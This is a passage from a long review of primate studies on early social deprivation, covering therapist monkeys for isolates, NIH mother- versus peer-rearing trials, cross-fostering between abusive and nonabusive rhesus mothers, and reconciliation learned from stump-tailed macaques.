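Melinda Novak and Harlow (1975) used two-month-old monkeys as therapists for monkeys that had been isolated for their first year, a group that had seemed beyond help. The isolates improved, and both Stephens and the orangutan review count the treatment as a success. Chamove notes that Novak and Harlow again had no control group. But untreated twelve-month isolates had shown almost no social behavior, so any substantial improvement is hard to attribute to age alone.

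In a study published in 1976, Cummins and Suomi followed treated six-month isolates for longer. According to Stephens, monkeys treated with therapists or surrogates had not relapsed, though those treated with surrogates had still only partly recovered. Untreated isolates had grown more hostile as they matured, so the old problems should have come back if therapist monkeys had only made young isolates temporarily more manageable.

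The 1971 report described the isolates at one year old, well before sexual maturity, so their normal play does not establish that they could later mate or raise an infant. Normal mounting seems to take much more practice than normal play, so a treated isolate could play normally at that age and still fail to mate as an adult.

### An isolate treated as an adult

Harlow and Suomi did not determine how old an isolate could be and still recover. In the first attempt to find out, in 1974, Gomber and Mitchell housed a 15-year-old male partial isolate with an infant for seven months. He began to interact with the infant but bit and slapped himself as before.

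Strongin, Gluck and Frank (1977), in *Development of Social Behavior in an Adult Total Isolate Rhesus Monkey*, tried the same treatment on a more severely deprived animal, a female that had spent her first nine months in total isolation at Wisconsin and had lived alone in a wire cage ever since. When she was 11 or 12 years old, they gave her a three-month-old infant as a permanent companion. They then watched her for five minutes a day for 20 weeks, recording which kinds of behavior occurred in each ten-second period.

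The table divides her recorded behavior into five categories. Before the infant arrived, the experimenters watched her alone for a week and in short meetings with four adults, one at a time. In the tenth week, they replaced the infant with an unfamiliar six-month-old male for a few short sessions.

| Behavior | Alone, before | With one adult, before | With infant, weeks 1–4 | With infant, weeks 17–20 | With strange infant, week 10 |
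|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance (self-biting, self-slapping, pacing) | 16.1% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Self-directed (grooming herself, inactivity) | 31.2% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| Social | – | 5.7% | 0.7% | 16.6% | 12.3% |
| Looking around, eating and drinking | 34.6% | 68.8% | 60.5% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| Moving about and handling objects | 18.0% | 17.0% | 27.7% | 20.0% | 23.8% |

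Her social behavior with the infant rose about 24-fold, a ratio that is large partly because she started near zero. Most of her recorded behavior at the end was still not social. But the change was real, and the kind of behavior changed too. In the earlier meetings with adults, the behavior counted as social had been mainly threats, fear grimaces, and collisions as she fled in panic, whereas with the infant she held it, groomed it, and let it suckle.

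The infant's growth probably does not explain the change. Young rhesus monkeys normally cling less as they get older, so contact should have fallen over the 20 weeks. Strongin and colleagues therefore concluded that the female had become more tolerant of touch. She also behaved similarly with the unfamiliar infant, so her tolerance was not limited to one companion.

Disturbance behavior did not fall reliably over the 20 weeks. It was already lower in the first month with the infant than when she was alone, so company may have reduced it immediately, but the experimenters observed her alone for only a week. Self-directed behavior rose sharply after the first month. The increase is not necessarily a bad sign, because the category included sleeping and ordinary grooming, and the behavior remained far below its level when she lived alone.

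The experimenters then took the infant away and put the female in a large run with six other adult isolates. Her social behavior fell to zero for the first two weeks, and disturbance behavior rose to 11% of recorded behavior. Although she had learned to live with infants, she was still avoiding the other adults months later.

However, the six adults were themselves isolates and were aggressive, so even a monkey with good social skills might have avoided them. Strongin and colleagues blamed both the stress of being with these adults and the female's long-established habits, and recommended treating self-injury directly rather than waiting for social contact to reduce it. Putting her with calm, socially experienced adults would have been a fairer test of what she had learned.

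### Evidence for and against a critical period

The idea of a critical period combines two claims: that company matters more at some ages than at others, and that an animal that misses it at the right age can never make up the loss. The therapist experiments are strong evidence against the second claim as it applies to play and physical contact, and they led McKinney and colleagues to reject any rigid critical period. But the experiments are not evidence against the first claim, and the much milder effects of isolation after six months of age support it.

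Treatment seems to work less well with age, but the adult isolates' limited progress could reflect habit as much as age, since they had spent many more years alone repeating the same disturbed behavior. Lack of contact does not explain it, because the female lived with her infant day and night, while the six-month isolates recovered with about ten hours of company a week. The results also vary. Two males that Missakian put into a social group as adults attacked themselves less, although Stephens reports that sexual behavior stayed disoriented after treatment.

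Monkeys can still accept company in old age and after many years alone. Reinhardt, in *Social Enrichment for Aged Rhesus Monkeys Who Have lived Singly*, describes 15 monkeys, 22 to 33 years old, that had not touched another monkey for more than ten years. Eleven received a weaned infant as a companion, and the other four lived in pairs. All the pairs got along for the following year without visible injuries. If these monkeys had grown up with company, as seems likely, that early experience may explain why they accepted companions. But sharing food and a cage peacefully requires less than behaving normally in a group. Kalcher-Sommersguter, Franz-Schaider and colleagues (2013), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Abnormal Behavior in Adult Ex-laboratory Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, also found that abnormal habits can persist in chimpanzees after they return to company.

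Rodents are easier than primates to isolate at precisely chosen ages, and experiments on them show that the harm from isolation at a sensitive age can be reversed. In *Pro-social 50-kHz ultrasonic communication in rats*, rats isolated just after weaning, when young rats play most, did not approach the high-pitched calls that rats make in friendly encounters. Rats isolated after adolescence still approached the calls. The rats isolated earlier regained the response after living with other rats again.

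*Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* reports a less hopeful result in mice. The mice spent two weeks alone just after weaning, then lived with at least two others for two months or more. As adults, they still did not respond to differences in another mouse's emotional state as normal mice do, and their helping behavior had not recovered. A different kind of companion might have helped them more, however, since their new companions were all their own age, and ordinary monkeys of the same age had also done little for Harlow's isolates.

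## Randomized comparisons of mother rearing and peer rearing

Isolated monkeys lacked a mother, playmates and all other company, so neither their problems nor their partial recovery can show what a mother in particular contributes. Later researchers studied this by comparing infants raised by their mothers with infants raised among peers. They also had ethical reasons to give up isolation. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* notes that isolation caused severe emotional problems and self-injury that were very hard to treat. The review adds that Harlow's group was trying to prove that infants need a mother's love, which today seems too obvious to need proof.

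### The National Institutes of Health program

The best-known program took place at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where Suomi ran a laboratory after leaving Wisconsin. J. Dee Higley was one of his main collaborators there. Staff assigned newborns to mother rearing, peer rearing or surrogate-peer rearing. Infants in the last two conditions spent their first 37 days in a nursery. Surrogate-peer-reared infants then spent two hours a day with age-mates and the rest of the time alone in a cage with a cloth-covered hot-water bottle hanging from the top. Between six months and one year of age, monkeys from all three conditions joined a single group of animals born in the same year.

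Mother-reared and peer-reared infants both have constant company, but of different kinds, so comparing them can test whether the kind of company an infant has early in life affects its later behavior.

### Later health and behavior in 231 monkeys

*Primate evidence on the late health effects of early-life adversity* (Conti, Hansman and colleagues, 2012) analyzed the records of 231 NIH monkeys born between 2002 and 2007. Of these, 122 were mother-reared, 57 peer-reared and 52 surrogate-peer-reared. Veterinarians examined each monkey four times a year, and a technician watched it for five minutes twice a year. The analysis used only records from after the monkeys' first year, once the groups were living together.

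The table gives the percentage of monkeys that ever showed each problem. For the two nursery groups, this is the mother-reared percentage plus the estimated effect of rearing, adjusted for year of birth and time spent at the center. An asterisk marks effects that remained significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

| Problem | Sex | Mother-reared | Peer-reared | Surrogate-peer-reared |
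|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive behavior | Male | 22% | 69%* | 88%* |
| Repetitive behavior | Female | 7% | 82%* | 73%* |
| Illness | Male | 72% | 73% | 90%* |
| Illness | Female | 65% | 71% | 81% |
| Wounds | Male | 39% | 43% | 38% |
| Wounds | Female | 51% | 76%* | 54% |
| Hair loss | Male | 37% | 39% | 53% |
| Hair loss | Female | 40% | 66%* | 52% |

Rearing had a very large effect on repetitive behavior, which the technician recorded in about 5% of observations of mother-reared males, 33% of those of peer-reared males and 52% of those of surrogate-peer-reared males. The most common form was sucking fingers or toes, but the category also included rocking and pacing. A monkey that sucks its fingers is much less disturbed than one that bites itself, so these percentages do not measure how severely the monkeys suffered.

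Only surrogate-peer-reared males became ill significantly more often. Veterinarians found illness at 27% of their examinations, compared with 15% for mother-reared males. When Conti and colleagues divided illness into types, only diarrhea showed a clear increase. Peer-reared males had no such increase, so constant company may have protected them even though they had no mother.

Peer-reared females had more wounds and hair loss than mother-reared females. They had also been more aggressive in infancy, which suggests that other monkeys bit them and pulled out their hair. On average, they weighed only 12 grams less than peer-reared males, while the difference between the sexes among mother-reared monkeys was 459 grams. Conti and colleagues suggest that growing up in small groups with males made the females develop more like males. But only 25 females were peer-reared, and the analysis used one-sided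 tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would raise the *p*-value for wounds from 0.046 to about 0.09. The result for repetitive behavior is much more secure.

The assignment was not perfectly random. The working-paper version, *Primate Evidence on the Late Health Effects of Early Life Adversity* (2012), reports that the laboratory preferred to leave firstborn infants with their mothers and that surrogate-peer rearing was more common in the older cohorts. The analysis adjusted for both. The paper also argues that formula feeding cannot be the only cause of the results, because both nursery groups drank formula but had different outcomes. This argument holds for illness in males but not for repetitive behavior in females, which was about equally frequent in both groups.

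Conti and colleagues attribute the effects to the lack of a secure attachment, and conclude that a normal social environment later in life does not make up for this lack. However, they did not measure attachment, and the nursery infants lacked all adults, not only their mothers. The later environment was also not entirely normal, because the monkeys in the group were all the same age. The records therefore show that the effects persisted after the monkeys moved into a larger group of age-mates, but not whether experienced adults could have reversed them.

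### Brain chemistry at rest and during separation

The 434-infant study by Wood and colleagues tested how rearing affects three brain chemicals, serotonin, norepinephrine and dopamine. When the infants were six months old, experimenters separated them from their mothers or peers for four days each week and reunited them for the other three, for four weeks. They measured the breakdown product of each chemical in spinal fluid taken before, during and after the separations, as a rough guide to how much of the chemical the brain was using.

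At rest, peer-reared infants had lower levels of the serotonin metabolite than mother-reared infants. During the separations, peer-reared infants had higher levels, because levels fell by 16% in mother-reared infants and 7% in peer-reared ones. Overall, peer-reared infants had about 13% less of the norepinephrine metabolite and about 7% more of the dopamine metabolite, although dopamine metabolite levels did not differ between the groups at rest.

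Wood and colleagues suggest that peer-reared infants develop a serotonin system that responds less to changing circumstances. They also mention the simpler explanation that losing a mother may be worse than losing age-mates. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the two groups lost different companions. A fairer test would expose both groups to the same event, such as a few hours in a strange room.

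*Biological Contribution to Social Influences on Alcohol Drinking* reports a similar result. Researchers gave 50-month-old monkeys sweetened alcohol for an hour a day, four days a week. Peer-reared monkeys normally drank more than mother-reared ones. When the researchers isolated the monkeys, the mother-reared ones began drinking as much as the peer-reared ones, whose drinking did not change. Peer-reared monkeys may already live in a state like the one separation produces in mother-reared monkeys, or they may mind being alone less.

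It is unclear whether any of these chemical differences are harmful. Wood and colleagues note that maltreated children tend to have raised norepinephrine, the opposite of what the team found in peer-reared monkeys. The team studied only infants, so the results do not show that the differences last. Many infants were also missing some samples, and the main serotonin comparison used only about 175 of the 434.

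Brain scans are also hard to compare with human results. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience* describes a study in which peer-reared juveniles had larger medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate regions, which are involved in controlling emotion. Human adults who were mistreated or severely stressed in childhood usually have smaller ones. The difference could be due to age, species or the kind of adversity, but there are too few monkey studies to tell which.

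### Stress hormones after a return to group life

In 2011 a Chinese group led by Xiaoli Feng reported a comparison of 13 monkeys separated from their mothers at birth with 22 mother-reared ones. According to *NO MOM NO PEACE FOR RHESUS MONKEYS*, a summary of the research, the separated monkeys had less cortisol, a stress hormone, in their hair after about three years of living in a group. Prolonged stress typically raises cortisol at first but later lowers it below normal. When people caught the monkeys, blood cortisol also peaked later in the separated ones. The separated monkeys sucked their fingers, paced and clasped themselves more, and sat beside other monkeys less.

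This was not a randomized trial. The keepers had removed the infants to protect them, for reasons that Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Abnormality of anxious behaviors and functional connectivity* for a similar sample of 14. In that sample, about 60% had inexperienced mothers, 20% had mothers without enough milk, and 20% were born in cold or rainy weather. Poor early health or genes inherited from an incompetent mother could therefore account for some of the differences.

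The NIH results make it less likely that being firstborn caused the repetitive behavior. Inexperienced mothers are mostly first-time mothers, so the Chinese keepers tended to separate firstborns from their mothers, whereas the NIH laboratory tended to keep them together. If being firstborn were the cause, the two colonies should have had opposite results, but in both, the monkeys raised without mothers showed far more repetitive behavior.

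The evidence that hormonal changes last is weaker. The working paper by Conti and colleagues cites a study in which differences in hair cortisol and anxious behavior between rearing groups had largely disappeared by age two. *Long-Term Effects of Adverse Maternal Care on Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal (HPA) Axis Function* followed infants mistreated by their mothers, whose cortisol was elevated in the first six months, but the effects disappeared by adolescence. These monkeys stayed with their mothers, so the result may not apply to separated infants. Feng's monkeys also had no adults in their later group, so their "normal" social life was as incomplete as that of the NIH monkeys.

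In the 2023 study, Feng and colleagues scanned the brains of 25 monkeys and looked for connections that differed between the rearing groups. One linked the amygdala, a region involved in fear, with part of the frontal lobe. Monkeys with a stronger connection spent less time on repetitive behavior. The researchers suggest that strengthening the connection might reduce the behavior, but a correlation cannot show which causes the other.

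### Attention, memory and self-control

Two further studies each tested 21 monkeys, 11 mother-reared and 10 peer-reared, that had moved from the NIH to France at age two. Both studies probably used the same animals, so their results are not independent.

In *Early social adversity modulates the relation between attention biases and socioemotional behaviour* (2021), Rayson, Massera and colleagues showed the monkeys pairs of five-second videos, one of a neutral face and the other of either a threat or lipsmacking, a friendly gesture. They subtracted the share of time each monkey spent looking at the neutral face from the share it spent looking at the expressive one. For threats, the difference averaged 0.39 in peer-reared monkeys and 0.19 in mother-reared ones. For lipsmacking, it averaged 0.03 in peer-reared monkeys, who had almost no preference for the friendly face, and 0.23 in mother-reared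 ones.

Peer-reared monkeys also scratched themselves, yawned and showed other signs of anxiety more often in their home groups, about 2.4 times every five minutes compared with 1.5 for mother-reared monkeys. A later *Author Correction* corrects the figures for this behavior and explains that "peer-reared" meant animals not raised by their mothers.

The lack of interest in lipsmacking is more relevant to values than most of these findings, because it concerns what a monkey finds attractive in others. Both groups grew up with company, so the kind of company seems to have affected this preference. But a monkey may look at a friendly face because it is pleasant, familiar or useful to watch, without caring about the other animal.

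Massera, Bonaiuto and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal effects of early psychosocial deprivation on macaque executive function*, tested monkeys' memory and self-control at ages three and a half and five. An experimenter hid food in one of two wells, blocked the monkey's view for a few seconds, then let it choose. After the monkey chose correctly twice in a row, the experimenter hid the food in the other well. To succeed, the monkey had to remember the new place and resist reaching for the old one. Mother-reared monkeys chose correctly more often and coped with longer delays at both ages.

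To separate memory from self-control, Massera and colleagues fitted a model to each monkey's choices. The probability of choosing the right-hand well is 1 / (1 + exp(−β*z*)), where *z* = *m* + *p*. The memory term is *m* = *w*₁*S* exp(−λ₁*d*), where *S* is 1 if the food is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, *d* is the delay, and λ₁ is how fast the memory fades. The term *p* adds up the monkey's last two choices, with a weight *w*₂ that is positive if the monkey tends to repeat them. β sets how strongly *z* determines the choice.

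Memory faded faster in peer-reared monkeys at both ages, and at age five they were also more inclined to repeat earlier choices. The memory result is more reliable. Doubling β and halving both weights leaves every prediction unchanged, so the estimated weights depend partly on the limits the researchers set, a problem that does not affect the rate of fading.

Even so, poor memory may not be the cause. The monkeys did the task alone in front of two people, and an anxious monkey may pay less attention to where the food goes. Massera and colleagues continued a trial only if the monkey looked at the food as they hid it, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Early experiments found little intellectual impairment even in total isolates, but they mostly used simpler tasks. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience* reports that both isolates and peer-reared juveniles had deficits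 on some tasks that require memory or a change of response, but also that mild early stress can improve self-control.

### Rank, aggression and the Wisconsin view

*Consequences of early adverse rearing experience* reports that monkeys from adverse rearing conditions, including peer rearing, tend to be less aggressive than others in infancy but more aggressive later. As adults, they groom and sit with others less, and tend to rank low. These later findings contradict the Wisconsin group's view that any rearing condition except isolation could produce socially normal monkeys.

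Other findings support the Wisconsin view. The same review cites recent work suggesting that modern peer rearing need not disturb aggression, rank, sexual behavior or emotion. It also describes infants that were housed with a series of different partners and came to behave much like mother-reared infants in a complex group. Neal and colleagues cite a study in which peer-reared rhesus monkeys were as friendly as mother-reared ones and no more aggressive, though they showed more abnormal self-directed behavior and tended to be more anxious.

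Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what researchers measured. Observers at Wisconsin mainly scored whether monkeys played, fought and mated in recognizable ways. A peer-reared monkey can do all of these and still pace its cage, watch threats more closely than a mother-reared monkey does, and forget sooner where food is. The results also depend on age, because peer-reared monkeys seem unusually peaceful if they are observed only in infancy.

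The early experiments were also too small to detect moderate differences. Conti and colleagues estimated that 51% of mother-reared females and 76% of peer-reared females suffer a wound. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about 57 females in each group. Wisconsin groups often had four to eight monkeys, which was enough to detect the severe effects of isolation but few smaller ones.

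The Wisconsin view is therefore roughly right if a normal monkey is one that can live and play with others. Constant company from age-mates seems to be enough for that, so a mother is not strictly necessary. But mother-reared and peer-reared monkeys differ reliably in repetitive behavior and probably in fearfulness, which suggests that early company also shapes which behaviors develop.

### Does a gene alter the effect of rearing?

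Peer-reared monkeys develop differently from one another, and some researchers attribute this to variation in the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that removes serotonin after its release. The gene has a long version and a less common short version that produces less of the protein. In 2002, NIH researchers reported that peer-reared monkeys with a short version had low levels of serotonin's breakdown product, while those with two long versions had levels similar to those of mother-reared monkeys.

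Wood and colleagues found the same pattern in a new sample. Peer-reared infants with two long versions of the gene averaged 424 units, and those with at least one short version averaged 362. Among mother-reared infants, the averages were 431 and 430. The gene therefore made a difference of about 62 units in peer-reared infants and almost none in mother-reared infants. This is called an interaction, because neither the gene nor the rearing condition alone predicts the result.

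The replication supports the original claim but does not settle it. The interaction was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and at most 27 of the about 138 infants analyzed were peer-reared and had a short version of the gene. The replication also used the same colony as the original study. An independent colony would be a stronger test, because relatives in one colony share many other genes that might be responsible for the effect.

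The finding also concerns a chemical in spinal fluid, not behavior. Wood and colleagues cite human studies in which the long version of the gene seemed to protect mistreated or institutionalized children. But much larger later analyses did not support the best-known claim about humans, that people with the short version are more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Inherited differences plausibly affect how well an infant monkey copes without a mother, but the evidence that this gene is responsible is limited.

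### Nursery-reared baboons

Neal and colleagues (2024) found that nursery rearing had no detectable effect on how often female baboons gave birth successfully. On average, 96% of births to 53 mother-reared females and 95% of births to 47 nursery-reared females produced a live infant. Keepers recorded ten cases of neglect in three and a half years, six by mother-reared mothers and four by nursery-reared mothers. Of the 22 infants that died in their group before age one, 15 had mother-reared mothers.

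These figures are weaker evidence about mothering than about fertility. Neal and colleagues do not report how many births each rearing group had in the years when they counted neglect and deaths, so the rates cannot be compared. The keepers checked that nursery infants behaved normally before moving them to each new stage of housing. If they held back the most disturbed animals, the breeding colony would contain mainly those that had coped well. Earlier research that Neal and colleagues review found more aggression and abnormal behavior in nursery-reared baboons well into adulthood.

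The baboons apparently did better than the peer-reared females in the Dutch rhesus colony described earlier, which gave birth as often as other females but lost more infants. Yet the baboons had lost their mothers within a day of birth, while most of the Dutch females had not. According to *Multigenerational Social Housing and Group-Rearing Enhance Female Reproductive Success*, 31 of the 35 females classed as peer-reared had spent their first year with their mothers before joining a peer group. Baboons may be hardier, as Neal and colleagues suggest, or the Dutch females may have missed something that young monkeys learn in a family group after their first year, such as how to handle infants. The daughters of the peer-reared Dutch females lost no more infants than other group-reared females.

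### The decline of maternal-separation research

Critics have long argued that separation experiments cause suffering and teach little. The American Anti-Vivisection Society's *Maternal Deprivation Report* argues that clinical studies and common sense had already established the harm of early deprivation, and that many of the detailed findings do not apply to pigtail macaques, let alone people. The differences between species support the criticism that the findings don't generalize. The claim that the harm was already established is less convincing as a criticism of the randomized trials, because clinicians cannot separate the effects of losing a mother from those of inheritance or poverty. Still, a more precise estimate of harm may not justify causing it, and decades of chemical measurements have not explained how the harm occurs.

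NIH staff were still taking newborns from their mothers in 2016, according to *Infant rhesus macaque (Macaca mulatta) personality and subjective well-being*. The center where the 21 monkeys in France were born has since closed. Massera and colleagues write that new separations of monkeys for research are now largely prohibited, and that they took these animals because they would otherwise have been killed for other medical research. Researchers are therefore unlikely to repeat the NIH trials with larger groups or in a second colony, which would be necessary to confirm the weaker findings.

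Researchers can still use existing animals and tissue. *Microglia Morphology in the Developing Primate Amygdala*, published in 2025, examined the brains of 23 monkeys from a separation experiment in Pittsburgh, including some used in earlier studies. Nurseries will continue to raise infants whose mothers reject or injure them. Keepers could randomly assign these infants to different kinds of companions, but not to their own mothers.

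Other researchers study hardship that they did not cause. *Impacts of illegal trade on socio-emotional and behavioural skills in macaques* examines animals from the illegal trade, although the early lives of such animals are often poorly known. Gonzalez, Sherer and Hernández‐Pacheco (2023) used 50 years of records from Cayo Santiago in *Differential effects of early life adversity on male and female rhesus macaque lifespan*. Females that reached adulthood after early adversity then had a lower risk of death, while males in the same position fared worse. The females' advantage may exist only because the weakest had already died.

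Experimenters can also make a mother's life harder without removing her infant by varying how much work she must do to find food, sometimes unpredictably. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience* reports that infants whose mothers faced unpredictable conditions played and explored less. Another method is to assign newborns at random to foster mothers, as in *Long-Term Alterations of Glucocorticoid Receptor Expression and CD4+ T Cells*, a study of 23 adolescents published in December 2025. This method keeps the main advantage of the NIH trials, random assignment, and gives every infant a mother, but 12 of the 23 grew up with foster mothers that abused them.

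## Experiments that change who raises the infant

An infant monkey deprived of companions may later behave abnormally because it missed lessons it needed or because the deprivation injured it. For decades, when females raised without mothers failed to care for their own infants, researchers took this as evidence that female monkeys learn mothering from others. Saltzman and Maestripieri (2011), in *The neuroendocrinology of primate maternal behavior*, think injury is more likely. They attribute the failures to brain changes from early trauma and highly artificial housing, and argue that the learning explanation went unchallenged because it fit the behaviorist psychology of the time.

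Experimenters can get a clearer answer by giving every infant company and varying who provides it. If each group comes to resemble its companions, company influences which behaviors develop and doesn't just allow development to proceed. With newborns, the usual method is cross-fostering, in which an unrelated mother raises the infant. If the infant grows up to resemble its birth mother, the cause is probably inheritance or conditions in the womb, whereas a resemblance to its foster mother probably comes from upbringing. Monkey mothers accept unrelated infants only in limited circumstances, so these experiments are usually small.

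### Newborns exchanged between abusive and nonabusive mothers

Even in ordinary social groups, some rhesus mothers repeatedly hurt their infants. *Maternal Care Patterns and Behavioral Development of Rhesus Macaque Abused Infants* (McCormack, Sanchez and colleagues, 2006) describes mothers that drag an infant by the tail or leg, crush it against the ground, throw it or step on it. In large captive groups, mothers abuse 5–10% of the infants born each year. Most mothers never do any of these things, so observers can easily identify the ones that do.

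Abuse runs in families, which could be due to inheritance or upbringing. To separate the two, primatologist Dario Maestripieri and his team swapped newborn females between abusive and nonabusive mothers at an outdoor research station in Georgia. Science News' *Mother Knows Worst* reports the results, which Maestripieri published in 2005. The team followed 31 females until each had her first infant, then watched her for three to four months. That was long enough to detect most abuse, which usually ends by the time an infant is three months old.

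| Birth mother | Who raised the female | Number of females | Number that abused their firstborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | Her own mother | 8 | 5 |
| Nonabusive | An abusive foster mother | 8 | 4 |
| Abusive | A nonabusive foster mother | 6 | 0 |
| Nonabusive | Her own mother | 9 | 0 |

Nine of the 16 females with abusive upbringings became abusive, compared with none of the 15 others. If upbringing made no difference, the chance that all nine would be among those 16 would be about 1 in 1,800. Whether the birth mother was abusive mattered much less. Five of the 14 females born to abusive mothers became abusive, compared with four of the 17 born to nonabusive mothers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

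The experiment was too small to rule out a contribution from inheritance. If a third of abusive mothers' daughters became abusive however they were raised, a group of six would still contain no abusers about 9% of the time. *Mechanisms underlying the intergenerational transmission of infant abuse in nonhuman primates* (Maestripieri, 2011) gives slightly different group sizes, totaling 32 females, but a difference of one animal hardly affects the result.

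Nine of the 16 females with abusive upbringings (56%) abused their firstborn and seven did not, so such an upbringing raises the risk of abuse but does not make it inevitable. Among people, roughly 30% of abused children become abusive parents, according to Science News. Maestripieri considers the monkeys an excellent model of human child abuse. Mason, who had studied isolates under Harlow, replied that researchers can seldom treat monkeys' social behavior as analogous to that of people.

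The results are also asymmetric, which matters for claims about values. An abusive upbringing often produced behavior that most rhesus mothers never show, while a nonabusive upbringing was followed by ordinary care. The nonabusive mothers may have taught their daughters to be gentle, or the daughters may have needed only to escape abuse. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because every female was raised by one type of mother or the other.

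### How abuse could pass from mother to daughter

A daughter might copy her mother's abuse, or the abuse might alter her response to stress and make her more likely to react aggressively to an infant. Exchanging newborns between mothers cannot separate these explanations, since an abusive foster mother exposes the daughter to both the example and the stress.

The daughter of an abusive rhesus mother may watch her abuse several younger siblings, because abusive mothers mistreat most of their infants, and rhesus females have about one infant a year and stay in their birth group. This makes copying more plausible than it would be if the daughter had to remember what happened in her own first three months and repeat it about four years later.

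The form of the abuse could be a better test. Maestripieri notes in his 2011 presentation that the physical pattern of abuse tends to differ between families. If daughters copy what they see, a female whose foster mother dragged infants should drag her own, even if her birth mother's family tended to crush them. If the abuse instead results from altered stress responses, she would have no particular reason to abuse infants the way her foster mother did.

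Maestripieri's team found some evidence for the stress explanation. They followed 43 infants that stayed with their birth mothers and 16 that had foster mothers, testing them every six months until age three. Abused infants had a stronger cortisol response to a hormone that activates the stress system. Infants whose mothers often pushed them away had lower levels of a serotonin metabolite in their spinal fluid, whether the mother was a birth or foster mother. Among abused females, those that later became abusive had lower levels of this metabolite than those that did not.

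The serotonin result is the most useful because it may help explain why only some abused females became abusive. But it is a correlation in a small group, and the females with low serotonin activity may also have had the most violent mothers.

McCormack and colleagues compared ten abusive mothers with ten others through their infants' first six months. The abusive mothers pushed their infants away more than four times as often. In the first three months, they held them belly to belly 54% of the time, compared with 63% for the other mothers. Their infants screamed about six times as often as the other infants. An infant fostered to an abusive mother therefore gets more rejection and less contact as well as more violence, and the violence may not be the most harmful part.

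Later experiments assigned newborns to foster mothers at random, but they have not settled whether abused daughters become abusive mothers. In *Long-Term Effects of Adverse Maternal Care on Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal (HPA) Axis Function*, researchers chose the foster mothers by how they had treated earlier infants. *Long-Term Alterations of Glucocorticoid Receptor Expression and CD4+ T Cells* examined stress-hormone receptors and immune cells, which may help explain how maltreatment affects health. Only four of the 12 maltreated adolescents in that study were female, too few to confirm that abused daughters become abusive mothers.

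Whether abuse passed from mother to daughter counts as culture depends on how it is passed on. De Waal and Bonnie (2009) use "culture" only for habits, skills and preferences that animals learn from one another. Abuse would meet this definition if daughters copied it, but not if it resulted from a damaged stress system. Upbringing is an instructive cause in both cases because it changes how a female treats her infant. But an impulsive mother may strike her infant without having any lasting preference for hurting it.

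### Rejection, rank and temperament

Mothers that are not abusive also differ in how often they push their infants away or hold them back, so researchers can study the effects of upbringing without abuse. *Maternal influences on primate social development* (Maestripieri, 2018) describes a 2007 study of rhesus females raised by foster mothers. As adults, these females pushed their own infants away about as readily as their foster mothers had pushed them away. The researchers found no such resemblance in protectiveness, meaning how closely a mother holds and restrains her infant. Daughters therefore seem to acquire some parts of their mothers' style but not others.

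Rank is a clearer case, because an infant adopted at birth by an unrelated female takes her rank rather than its birth mother's. The adoptive mother joins in its fights, so it beats monkeys she outranks and loses to those that outrank her. Eventually the lower-ranking monkeys give way to the youngster, and the higher-ranking ones threaten it, even when she doesn't intervene. The youngster also watches whom she attacks and whom she avoids. Who raises a monkey therefore determines whom it defers to, although its rank depends on how other monkeys treat it as well as on what it has learned.

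Maestripieri concludes in his 2018 review that monkey mothers rarely teach their young deliberately. One of the few exceptions is walking, which a rhesus mother teaches by backing away from her infant while making faces that encourage it to follow. Infants learn mostly from what their mothers do for other reasons and from their mothers' companions.

Some traits resemble the birth mother's instead. In *Similarities in affiliation and aggression between cross‐fostered rhesus macaque females*, Maestripieri (2003) compared ten fostered females with their birth and foster mothers over the females' first three years. Their rates of social contact and aggression resembled those of their birth mothers, and he found no clear resemblance to their foster mothers at any age. With only ten females, he could have missed a weak effect of upbringing, but he would probably have seen a strong tendency to copy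 a foster mother's aggressiveness.

A much larger study, *Inheritance of hormonal stress response and temperament*, also found that inheritance affects temperament. It used family records of 2,661 captive rhesus infants that observers had rated for nervousness, gentleness and confidence during a short separation from their mothers. Inherited differences accounted for an estimated 26% to 46% of the variation in the traits studied, including cortisol levels. The researchers found no sign that sharing a mother made infants more alike than their genes would predict. However, the infants were only three to four months old, and the result does not rule out effects of rare experiences such as severe abuse.

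A female could therefore inherit her general level of aggression and still learn from her foster mother whom to threaten. The 2018 review also concludes that young monkeys' choice of playmates and sexual partners, and females' interest in infants, depend relatively little on their mothers. These preferences seem to need a normal social group to develop. If so, early company mainly allows them to develop rather than shaping them, at least as far as the mother is concerned. Other companions can have more influence, since males that grow up only with males mate differently from males in mixed groups.

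### Rhesus monkeys housed with stump-tailed macaques

Abusive foster mothers harm their infants as well as setting an example, so part of their influence comes from trauma. In *Modification of Reconciliation Behavior Through Social Experience* (1993), de Waal and Johanowicz avoided this problem by giving young rhesus monkeys more peaceful companions. They studied reconciliation, a friendly reunion between two opponents soon after a fight.

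Rhesus monkeys rarely reconcile, but stump-tailed macaques, which have a more relaxed hierarchy, often do. *Comparison of the reconciliation behavior of stumptail and rhesus macaques* (de Waal and Ren, 1988) describes a typical stump-tail reunion, in which one animal, usually the lower-ranking, presents its hindquarters and the other clasps its haunches. Stump-tails reconcile often with all kinds of partners, not only close companions.

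De Waal and Johanowicz housed juvenile rhesus monkeys with juvenile stump-tailed macaques for five months, then observed the rhesus monkeys with only their own species. Control rhesus monkeys of the same ages and sexes went through the same procedure without meeting stump-tails. The proportion of fights that ended in reconciliation tripled in the rhesus monkeys that had lived with stump-tails. The difference from the controls emerged gradually while the two species lived together, and it persisted after the stump-tails left.

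The rhesus monkeys continued to reconcile more often after the stump-tails had gone, which cannot be explained by stump-tails approaching them. They had not become friendlier in every way, since they groomed less over the same period. They also became less aggressive, which complicates the result slightly. Reconciliation was measured as a share of fights, so fewer fights would not automatically raise it, but milder fights may be easier to make up after.

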